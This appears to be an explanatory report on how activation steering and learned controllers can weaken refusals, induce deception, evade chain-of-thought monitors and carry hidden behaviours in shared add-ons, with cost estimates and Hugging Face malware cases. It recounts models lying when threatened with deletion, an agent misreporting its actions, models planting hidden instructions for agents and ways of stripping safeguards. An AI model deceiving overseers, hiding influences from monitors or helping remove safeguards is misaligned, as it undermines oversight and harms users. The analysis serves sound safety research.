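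The 42% is an extreme case. It appears only in the caption to the paper's opening illustration, and Li and colleagues write in the text that shifts without an attack prompt are typically under 15 points. For the same model, the average shift over all behaviours and strengths was 3.3 points without an attack prompt and 20.6 points with one that dictated the opening of the answer. Some vectors made the models safer. The more reliable finding is that unrelated steering makes weak attacks work much better or much worse, depending on the vector.

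In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied developers who steer their own models for innocent reasons. They tested three older models on 400 harmful requests. One vector, built from harmless data and meant to stop needless refusals, reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero but raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector for producing answers in JSON, a data format, raised the rate on Llama-2-7B from zero to 11.5%.

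Steering also made attacks by prompt alone more effective. One automated attack succeeded on Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The attackers in this experiment had no access to the steering, which the developer had already applied.

### Why an unrelated vector affects refusal

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap with the refusal direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the refusal direction is r = (1, 0), and a vector for some other behaviour is v = (−3, 4). Adding v mostly changes the second number, but it also lowers the first by 3, which pushes the model away from refusing. The cosine between v and r is −0.6.

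If overlap is the cause, this cosine should predict how a vector affects safety. Li and colleagues tested this by running a regression for each model, with one data point per behaviour. Under the attack that dictates the opening of the answer, the cosine accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. It accounted for almost none in the smallest model, which still showed the expected pattern under other conditions.

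They then removed the overlap with r. In the example, that means replacing v with (0, 4), which leaves the first number unchanged. The effect on safety fell by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. It should have almost vanished if the overlap were the whole explanation.

So the overlap predicts the damage very well but causes only a modest part of it. To explain the rest, Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve further directions that v also overlaps, or that later layers may turn what remains of v back into a push against refusal. Either explanation would fit the results. Each regression uses only nine points, so the high correlations also warrant some caution.

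Xiong and colleagues found that the compliance and JSON vectors changed the predicted probabilities most at the start of an answer, where a model normally either apologises or begins to help. Once it has begun to help, it tends to carry on. They also mapped the activations in two dimensions, and about 60% of the steered harmful prompts landed on the side where harmless prompts usually lie. This kind of map distorts distances, so the 60% is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

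Researchers also need to judge the complete answer, because a model can start with a refusal and still produce harmful content. Tian et al. examined a model after fine-tuning on harmful material and found 32 requests for which it was at least 90% likely to start with a refusal. In 22 of those cases, it went on to produce harmful content. This result comes from fine-tuning, not from steering.

### Do newer models resist better?

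The developer of a recent editing method claimed that removing a refusal direction increasingly fails on newer models. Young tested this by editing the weights of five pairs of models, each consisting of an older and a newer release from the same family. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that Young had not used to make the edits.

The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The third column averages the results of several methods that remove estimated directions, and the last column gives the results of a method that optimises the edit without estimating a direction.

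| Release pair | Before any edit | After removing directions | After an optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals were not consistently harder or easier to remove from the newer models. Removing directions worked far less well on the newer OLMo model than on its predecessor, but the optimised edit worked about equally well on both. In the Gemma pair, the optimised edit worked much better on the newer model. An auditor who tested only one pair or one method could therefore conclude either that refusals are getting harder to remove or that they are getting easier.

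The choice of judge matters because an edited model often mixes refusal with compliance. It may answer a question at length and then add a disclaimer. A search for refusal phrases counts that answer as a refusal, but a judge that reads the whole answer may not. When Young counted phrases near the start of the answers, the two measures agreed on average but differed by about seven points for a typical edited model. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so it isn't clear which measure was more accurate.

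How often a model refuses also depends on the prompts. After directions were removed, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, but seven points lower on the public test sets.

The effort allowed for each edit also matters. Young gave every search the same number of attempts and limited how far the edited model could drift from the original. Other people had published edited copies of some of the same models, and a few of these refused much less often, at 1.4% instead of 14.0% for the newer large Qwen model and 0.7% instead of 10.8% for the newer OLMo. A more persistent person may therefore reach a lower refusal rate than a limited search does.

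The results also vary by chance. When Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models from a different random start, the refusal rate typically changed by about nine points and once by 25. The 14.2-point difference in the last cell of the table disappeared. Of the increases in resistance among the four larger pairs, only OLMo's held up under both of Young's estimates of this variation. Developers have begun to train models against such edits, so future releases may differ more clearly, but a newer release date alone is not evidence that a model is more resistant.

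### Willingness and ability

A model that stops refusing may still fail at the task. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, editing coding models made them agree to insert vulnerabilities into software but did little to improve their ability to do so, which depended on their size.

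Edits can also reduce a model's ability. Scores for Young's main set of 42 edited models changed only slightly, by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average across five tests of general ability, but a more aggressive edit of the newer Gemma model lowered its score on a coding test by 53 points. Young's refusal rates don't show whether the answers were useful, because about two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals hit the length limit before they finished.

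These experiments show that removing refusals adds little skill, but it can still be dangerous if the model is already skilled. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of one such model, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

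*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from two hacking tests. On the first, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. On the second, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, had scored zero.

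Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations in its own assessment. The success rates are still low, but an attacker can run a model many times and needs only one working exploit.

Anthropic's tests did not use a learned controller and hardly needed one, since simpler techniques easily removed refusals. But the tests show that the stakes are higher with a more capable model. Without refusals, a model like GLM-5.3 can capably help a person with little expertise carry out attacks, while a weak model mostly gives bad advice.

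### What carries over to controllers

The finding that pushing a model's activations along one direction can suppress refusals applies well to controllers, and Chen and colleagues got a similar result with a module that is close to a controller. The limit on skill also applies, so a controller may bring out abilities the model already has but can't supply knowledge that training never gave it.

A controller is much less likely than a fixed vector to cause side effects. In tests by Li and colleagues, fixed vectors lowered one Llama model's score on a knowledge test by up to 8.5 points. A controller could mostly avoid this loss by staying inactive on ordinary questions. The adapter from Tan and colleagues suggests that training can achieve this selectivity, although refusals also weakened in a neighbouring field.

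The overlap test may not work for controllers. It predicts a vector's effect on safety from the angle between that vector and the refusal direction, which makes sense when the push always goes the same way. But the gate that Hsu and colleagues trained can reverse its push, and it often worked along random directions. A developer who adds a gate for a harmless purpose would therefore have to test the whole system on harmful requests with the gate running.

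Young's comparison doesn't show whether a learned controller would remove a model's refusals. A model that keeps refusing after someone removes a direction from its weights might or might not keep refusing when a controller changes its activations to suit each input. Running the same release pairs with a learned controller would settle this.

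## Can a controller make a model deceive people?

Steering can make a model give false answers, sometimes even when it has been told to be honest. The experiments showing this used fixed vectors or fixed rules, so they are indirect evidence about a controller that learns when to deceive. An ordinary instruction can also make a model lie, which raises the question of what steering would add.

### What counts as deception

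Researchers use the word "deception" for at least three things. A model can make a false statement, which may be a simple mistake. It can write dishonestly, for instance by flattering or manipulating the reader. Or it can deceive strategically, which means stating something it represents as false in order to reach a goal.

Suppose a model answers a buyer's questions about a used car with faulty brakes. If it confuses the car with another and says the brakes are sound, it has made a false statement. If it dodges the question and compliments the buyer's taste, its manner is dishonest even if every sentence is true. If it has the inspection report, works out that telling the truth would lose the sale, and then says the brakes are sound, it is deceiving strategically.

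*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes between misleading output that is only a result of training and output aimed at a goal that benefits from deception. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) propose a stricter test for models that write out their reasoning, which must state both the truth and the choice to depart from it, and show how the lie serves the task.

A model can lie more often without deceiving more strategically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model to lie more often may only teach it simple lies, perhaps as a reflex. Steering may have the same limitation. A reflexive lie can still hurt someone, but a model that lies by reflex may be less able to keep its lies consistent when the victim asks questions.

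### False statements and conspiracy theories

Beaglehole and colleagues used fixed vectors to steer models towards dishonesty and towards hallucination, the confident invention of facts. When asked whether forest fires cause earthquakes, one steered model gave a pseudo-mathematical estimate of the percentage of fires that do. They also combined vectors to get dishonest answers in verse or Shakespearean English. They gave examples but no success rates for these results.

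UC San Diego's account of the later *Science* study includes similar examples, with claims about NASA and the COVID vaccine. All of these statements are false, but the examples don't show that the models represented them as false.

These demonstrations also did not test whether anyone would believe the answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied this without steering in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The study found that language models can persuade people to believe such theories, so a model that argues for one could do real harm, whether or not a controller made it do so.

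### Persona vectors and dishonest traits

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, software can derive one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, using the usual subtraction of averages. Researchers can use the vector to strengthen the trait, suppress it or monitor a model for it.

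Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied this method to 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Steering scored 71.3 on the group of harmful traits, which included deception, manipulation and sycophancy, and a written instruction to play the part scored 69.4.

Although the two methods nearly tied overall, their results varied widely by trait. Steering beat the instruction by more than 60 points on hallucination, so it presumably did worse than the instruction on some other traits. Bas and Novak name power-seeking and sycophancy among the biggest gains, but not deception. Their judge also scored the manner of an answer, specifically how strongly it expressed a trait.

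Steering badly damaged the writing. Across all 50 behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with instructions. Text that wanders off the subject is unlikely to fool many people. However, the steered average appears to include very strong steering, so a carefully tuned vector would probably produce more coherent text.

A single vector can also shift many behaviours at once. Some models fine-tuned into one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, start to behave badly on unrelated tasks. This is called emergent misalignment. Herbster and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies of steering and this effect. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a single "misalignment direction" could produce and remove the effect, and that different fine-tuning datasets led to similar directions. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan found that a vector derived from one bad example had broad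 effects.

A replication of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a LessWrong forum post, provides much weaker evidence. A vector for the idea of automated grading raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33 and lowered its agreeableness score from 77 to 62, but didn't change its Machiavellianism or psychopathy scores. A random vector also raised the power-seeking score, to 24. The person who ran the replication called it rushed.

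### Experiments closer to strategic deception

Wang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. They gave the model a fact, asked a yes-or-no question about it, and told the model it could choose whether to lie. The model never lied without steering, but with a fixed steering vector it lied 40% of the time, and another 8% of its responses broke the rules of the task.

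Wang and colleagues describe this as deception without explicit prompting, but the model had permission to lie, which weakens that description. In their printed example, the steered model reasons that the user may want a lie and then supplies one. This is closer to following what it takes to be an instruction than to pursuing a goal. In other cases, the model first reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave a false one. Those cases don't fit the authors' own definition, under which the reasoning should justify the lie.

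A threat in the prompt worked better than the vector. When told in the prompt that it would be deleted for telling the truth, the model lied at least 60% of the time on every set of questions.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether steering could override an instruction to be honest. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham calculated a fixed vector from the prompts with instructions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication (inventing something false) and omission (leaving out the truth). The table gives the average scores.

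| Prompt | Type of deception | Without steering | Steered towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 |
| Incentive to deceive, no instruction | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 |
| Incentive to deceive, no instruction | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 |
| Instruction to deceive | Fabrication | 92.8 | – |
| Instruction to deceive | Omission | 80.2 | – |

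Even when a model was told to be honest, the vector made it about as deceptive as one told to deceive. Because the prompt contained the truth, a fabricated answer contradicted information the model had. That meets half of the definition of strategic deception. The other half is that the model lies in order to reach a goal, which the judge did not assess. Luikham tested only one model. The judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

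Results on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, were less dramatic. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified features that were active during deception. Strengthening the ten most common ones made 21% of honest responses deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive responses honest. Weakening the same features removed the deception in every case. At least in this model, the features were far more useful for stopping deception than for causing it.

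### Hiding an influence on the answer

A model can also mislead by leaving something out of its written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) added irrelevant details to tasks, such as a passing remark about an airline's labour practices, and recorded when these changed a model's choice. A second model then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the choice.

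In an exploratory test on Qwen3-8B, fixed steering vectors reduced how often this monitor detected the influence. Duzan and Stickland call the result preliminary. They tested only coding tasks, and the effect did not generalise across settings. A model that does not disclose an influence is also not necessarily lying, because it may not represent the detail as a reason for its choice.

### Steering towards honesty

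The same techniques can make a model more honest, and the evidence for this is at least as strong. Herbster and colleagues tried honesty steering on AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator discovered the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of cases with honesty steering, and in 42% to 44% without any steering.

The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool reached only 35% to 39%, slightly worse than no steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute their improvement to better examples for calculating the steering vector and to a method that changes only activations on the dishonest side of a boundary. An auditor with a poorly made vector could therefore miss a hidden behaviour and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

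Honesty steering also worked on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Contradicting a stated belief is closer to lying in the strict sense than merely making a false statement. Steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. In Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with one method and 20% with another.

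An honesty vector can still work after someone alters a model's weights. Herbster and colleagues calculated one from the original Llama model and applied it to a copy that fine-tuning on risky financial data had made broadly misaligned. The copy's MASK score rose from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%. Auditors who have a trusted original could prepare the vector before they see a suspicious copy. However, this copy and the AuditBench models all had altered weights, so it is unclear whether honesty steering would also work against a controller that pushes the activations the other way.

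*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports more modest results for an AI agent that misreported its actions. Honesty steering cut the share of false reports from 77% to 52% in 196 new episodes, but the effect did not carry over to an end-to-end test. Directions that were good at detecting lies failed to reduce them, and some wrecked the reports. Luikham also found that the best signals for detecting deception were not the best directions for steering it. A direction's success at detecting lies is therefore weak evidence that it can switch lying on or off.

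### What steering adds to an instruction to lie

People who want a model to lie can usually just tell it to, so a controller would be worth the trouble only if it offered something a prompt doesn't. In one condition of *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), models instructed to lie gave deceptive answers 98.92% of the time. An instruction can also supply facts, which a steering vector can't. When Bas and Novak had Llama-3.1-8B imitate public figures, instructions scored 89.1 and steering scored 51.4, so a fraudster impersonating a particular person would probably do better with a prompt.

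Steering might make deception more **persistent**, because it acts throughout a conversation. In the same study of deception attacks, some models kept up a lie over several turns, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 largely stopped deceiving after their first answer. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering kept working over five turns, even though the model had instructions to conceal its failures. None of these studies tested whether steering towards deception also lasts over several turns.

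**Selectivity** would let a model lie about one subject, or to one kind of person, and answer honestly otherwise. A learned controller should have its clearest advantage over a fixed vector here, but none of these experiments trained a module to decide when to lie. The selective adapter from Tan and colleagues shows that training can confine a change in refusals to one field, which makes selective deception plausible.

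Honesty steering shows how selectivity can fail. On Llama, many ordinary exam questions produced activations on or near the dishonest side of Herbster and colleagues' boundary. One of their methods therefore intervened unnecessarily, and the model's score on a knowledge test fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. A prompt can also name the subjects it applies to, so a controller would be more selective only if it followed such limits more reliably.

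The best-supported claim is that a controller's influence doesn't appear in the visible prompt. In Luikham's experiment, the model deceived even though its prompt contained an instruction to be honest. Glover's blog post *Caught and Corrected* describes using steering to move a model from deception back to honesty. A written instruction to be honest had a success rate of only 1% to 11%, and Glover presents steering as the better remedy.

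Steering also leaves no instruction for the model to repeat. Duzan and Stickland found that models instructed to hide an influence often revealed the instructions in their reasoning, and the monitor caught between 60% and 94% of these cases. But steering doesn't guarantee concealment, since the steered QwQ-32B wrote in its reasoning that it had to lie.

Steering doesn't show up in the prompt, but how much this helps a deceiver depends on who is being deceived. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see the company's instructions, so a dishonest company could simply instruct the model to lie, without any steering. People who run a model themselves can read the whole prompt, but if an add-on they had installed caused the deception, they would find nothing wrong in the prompt.

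## Can an add-on carry a hidden behaviour?

Someone who downloads a steering add-on from a stranger has little to go on besides its description. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the description can be accurate and still omit the add-on's real purpose. Their add-on, which contains a learned controller, made models refuse harmful requests more often, as advertised, but also made them mention a chosen brand when people asked ordinary consumer questions. This is direct evidence that an add-on with a learned controller can carry a hidden behaviour, and direct evidence is rare in research on misuse.

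Suppose a shop attaches a free safety add-on to the open-weight model behind its customer assistant. If the add-on also steers the model towards one brand, customers get biased advice that neither they nor the shop agreed to.

People already share files of this kind. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, point to ready-made vectors for several popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They add that people still share vectors much less than whole models. Most of these files are fixed vectors, so very few people may be downloading learned controllers yet.

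### What steering libraries check

Yan and colleagues audited eight open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that load steering add-ons and apply them to a model. None of the eight verifies a digital signature, which shows who published a file, or a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The library therefore gives a user no way to tell whether an add-on is the one its author released. (A signature would not expose a dishonest author, who can sign a malicious file as easily as a harmless one.)

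All eight libraries let an add-on read and write the activations at any layer. Steering consists of writing to the residual stream, so a steering library has to allow writes. It could still limit how far an add-on pushes the activations, but none of the eight does. None monitors the add-on's effects while the model runs, so a user who wants to know them has to test for them.

The most serious finding is that four of the eight libraries can run code from an add-on while loading it. That code can do whatever the user's own programs can do, such as read saved passwords, whereas an add-on that contains only numbers can do harm only through the model's output. Seven of the eight libraries have access to the computer's files.

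The count of four is less reliable than the rest of the audit. Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, but their table lists other formats for one of the four libraries. They also clear a library that uses files from PyTorch, the leading model-building software, which saves in pickle by default.

From version 2.6, PyTorch's standard loading function no longer runs arbitrary code from these files by default, according to *BC-Breaking Change*, a PyTorch notice to developers. The danger in any one library therefore depends on which version of PyTorch it uses and whether its developers have turned the protection off.

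### A safety add-on that advertises

For the demonstration, Yan and colleagues chose six brands: Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes. They asked five models neutral consumer questions and counted how many answers mentioned the chosen brand. They also sent the models harmful requests and counted refusals. They tested each model without an add-on, with one that only strengthened refusal, and with the malicious one.

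On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that mentioned Coca-Cola rose from 26.7% without an add-on to 97.8% with the malicious one. It was 28.9% with the honest add-on, which means stronger refusal doesn't explain the rise. Both add-ons raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 84% to 98%, so a user who tested only this advertised function would have found them equally good.

The other models showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The figures in the table are percentages, and those for mentions are averages over the six brands.

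| Model | Brand mentioned, no add-on | Brand mentioned, malicious add-on | Harmful requests refused, no add-on | Harmful requests refused, malicious add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.5 | 80.7 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 94.1 | 84 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.1 | 81.1 | 16 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 75.2 | 96 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 76.7 | 92 | 96 |

Brand mentions rose by an average of about 49 percentage points across all 30 pairs of model and brand, compared with 71 for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest rise was 18 points, for Adidas on the larger Qwen model.

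The malicious add-on did provide its advertised benefit, which was very large on Mistral-7B. In a separate comparison, it had a refusal rate of 100%, compared with 94% for AlphaSteer and 92% for the controller from Hegazy and colleagues, both legitimate safety methods. Yan and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and may have tuned their own add-on more carefully. Even so, someone choosing a safety add-on by its refusal rate could easily have picked the malicious one.

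### How much the demonstration proves

An answer counted as a success if it mentioned the brand at all. A reply that listed Coca-Cola among five soft drinks would count, and it's hard to call that manipulation. Some brands were also common without any add-on. Nike appeared in 60% of the smaller Qwen model's answers and Adidas in 53% of the larger one's. The rise in mentions is therefore a better measure of the add-on's effect than the final percentage.

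The abstract gives the highest success rate as 97.8%, but the full results include 100% for Nike on Llama-3.1-8B. The discrepancy doesn't weaken the finding, because Nike started at 48.9% on that model and so rose less than Coca-Cola did.

As a closer measure of promotion, Yan and colleagues also checked what share of the answers that mentioned the brand were positive. For Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose from 41.7% to 95.5%. For Nike on the smaller Qwen model, it rose only from 81.5% to 84.2%. The add-on was also supposed to keep competitors out of the answers, but the published results don't show how often competitors appeared. The study also didn't test whether the answers would change what anyone bought.

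The test sets were small. The published percentages are consistent with 45 consumer questions per brand and 50 harmful requests per model. The main result would then be a rise from 12 answers to 44, which chance can't plausibly explain. But a single answer would change a percentage by at least two points, so small differences between brands or models mean little.

The five models have between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. A similar add-on may well work on larger models, because Beaglehole and colleagues found them easier to steer with fixed vectors. However, steering towards a brand may not scale in the same way.

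Advertising a soft drink is also mild compared with sabotage. Developers don't normally train models to avoid the word "Coca-Cola", so the add-on had little training to counteract. To insert security flaws into software, a model would have to write code that still worked, with a flaw in a place where it mattered. The experiment doesn't show that a controller could make a model do that reliably. But somebody might pay to promote things other than a brand, and biased advice about a medicine or an election could do more damage than biased advice about shoes, even if the add-on were no more sophisticated.

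Aidakhmetov and colleagues (2026) and *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) report related risks from poisoned steering data. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, report a related risk from steering made permanent in a model's weights. These papers studied fixed vectors and weight edits, so their evidence about learned controllers is indirect.

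Yan and colleagues also say that a defence that acts while the model runs cut the add-on's success rate by 80%, but they give no table of results for it.

### Ordinary malicious code is the simpler threat

An attacker who can persuade strangers to install a file may not need steering. Malicious code can steal passwords or take over a computer regardless of the model, whereas a steering add-on has to match a particular model and helps the attacker only if people act on the model's answers.

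Pickle files have long been the usual way to hide malicious code in model files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which can include almost any command, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Almost all the malicious models known on the site at the time used the format.

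In its documentation page *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face warns about the danger of pickle files and advises people to load models only from sources they trust. The site displays the outside functions that each pickle file uses. Safer formats exist, including one that stores only the weights.

These protections have gaps. Kellas and colleagues found that scanners missed some malicious models and raised false alarms about harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader is stricter, but it couldn't load at least one model in 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and developers sometimes respond to such failures by turning the restriction off. Their own tool, which determines what each kind of model legitimately needs to do, blocked all 84 malicious models in the researchers' test and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

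A learned controller can expose the user to ordinary malware as well as to biased answers. A safe format can hold a fixed vector, but a controller also needs a program to calculate the push. If the steering library doesn't already include that program, the add-on has to supply it, and the user must then run a stranger's code.

### Real cases so far

Attackers have repeatedly planted malicious code on Hugging Face. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. There were probably fewer victims than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer thought somebody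 had almost certainly inflated the figures to make the repository look legitimate.

An AI agent made a less successful attempt in November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes findings by the security company JFrog about an agent that published fake models containing a program to steal login details. The program first ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

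The closest real case to a hidden behaviour in a model became public the same month. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a file several times.

Two of the five were advertised as "uncensored" models, to attract users who wanted a model without refusals. Each contained a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Their publisher later added instructions, invisible to the user, for the model to ask the user to run a command that would start the program. Another publisher's models carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. These attackers changed how a model behaved with a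 few lines of concealed text, and needed neither training nor access to activations. The files were in a format that many people consider safer than pickle.

None of these cases involved a steering add-on, and no malicious one is known outside research. This is weak evidence that none exists, because Düzgün searched for hidden programs and hidden instructions, and a vector that promotes a brand contains neither. A victim would also have less to report than someone whose passwords had been stolen, since a model that recommends Coca-Cola slightly too often doesn't look broken. A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that few people share steering files, but that reason will weaken if more people start sharing them.

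## What does a controller cost, and what does it add to simpler methods?

Training a controller is cheap for anyone who can already run the model it is meant for. Hegazy and colleagues trained theirs on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The bigger obstacles are the hardware needed to run the largest models and the skill needed to make a controller work. Simpler methods are also cheap and already do much of what a misuser would want, so the low cost of controllers doesn't by itself make them a new danger.

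### Data and computation

Finding a fixed direction takes little computing time or data. UC San Diego reports that Beaglehole and his co-authors needed less than a minute on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and fewer than 500 examples to find a concept in a model and steer towards it. A controller also needs examples of when to intervene and when to stay inactive. These are easy to get; Hegazy and colleagues took theirs from two existing datasets.

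Most of the computation for a controller like theirs goes into running each training prompt through the language model once, to record the activations. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads. For 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens and a model with eight billion parameters, that comes to:

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10,000 × 100 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

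6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Pretraining takes about 45 million times as much computation as recording the activations. A graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations per second would need a little over five minutes to record the activations and about 450 years to do the pretraining.

Training the small network afterwards adds little computation. For a network with 42 million weights, a hundred passes through 10,000 examples would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, under 2% of the number needed to record the activations.

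An end-to-end gate like the one from Hsu and colleagues takes more computation, because the error signal must travel back through the frozen model on every pass. If the target answers are as long as the prompts, one pass takes roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with about 9.6 × 10¹⁶ for fine-tuning all the model's weights on the same text. Full fine-tuning also needs far more memory, but training a small adapter instead avoids most of the extra memory use. A misuser therefore has little computational reason to choose a controller over fine-tuning.

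Published prices for the older methods are also low. *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley's CTC Sentinel article on terrorist misuse, cites two studies from 2023. In one, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model. In the other, fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, for less than $200, cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. Young reports that abliteration takes a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor.

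### Storage, speed and skill

A controller takes up little space. At two bytes per weight, one with 42 million weights takes about 84 megabytes, while the eight-billion-parameter model it steers takes 16 gigabytes. The gate from Hsu and colleagues, together with its directions, would fit in about half a megabyte. An abliterated model is usually a complete new copy of the weights. Storing 20 variants of a very large model as one copy and 20 controllers could therefore save a lot of space, although 20 fine-tuning adapters would save nearly as much.

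The controller's own arithmetic is negligible, at about 0.5% of the computation the model does for a single token. Even so, Hegazy and colleagues describe the delay it causes as moderate. Their method was much faster than an older one designed to make models more truthful, but slower than CAST, the cut-off rule from Lee and colleagues. The delay probably comes from the added software, which has to act at every layer while the model runs.

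A weight edit avoids this delay. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of selected parts of a model, notes that these edits leave the normal computation intact and work with the software that companies use to serve models quickly. The delay would matter to a company with thousands of customers, but hardly at all to someone who runs a private copy.

The skill required is a larger obstacle. Young notes that fully automated abliteration tools are publicly available, so a person can use them without understanding how they work. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare ways of adapting models in *From Weights to Activations*. They find that steering has no equivalent tools yet, and that people who use it still rely on custom code and manual tuning.

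A controller also fits only one model. Hegazy and colleagues think theirs is unlikely to work on a different architecture without retraining, because the activation patterns differ. Whoever makes a controller must repeat the work for each new model, while someone who edits weights with an automated tool can mostly just rerun the tool. Making a controller takes skill, but a person who downloads a finished one for the right model needs little more than a library to load it.

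### Running the largest models

The hardware needed to run the best open-weight models is a much bigger obstacle than the controller. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. Even the compressed weights are far too large for any consumer graphics card.

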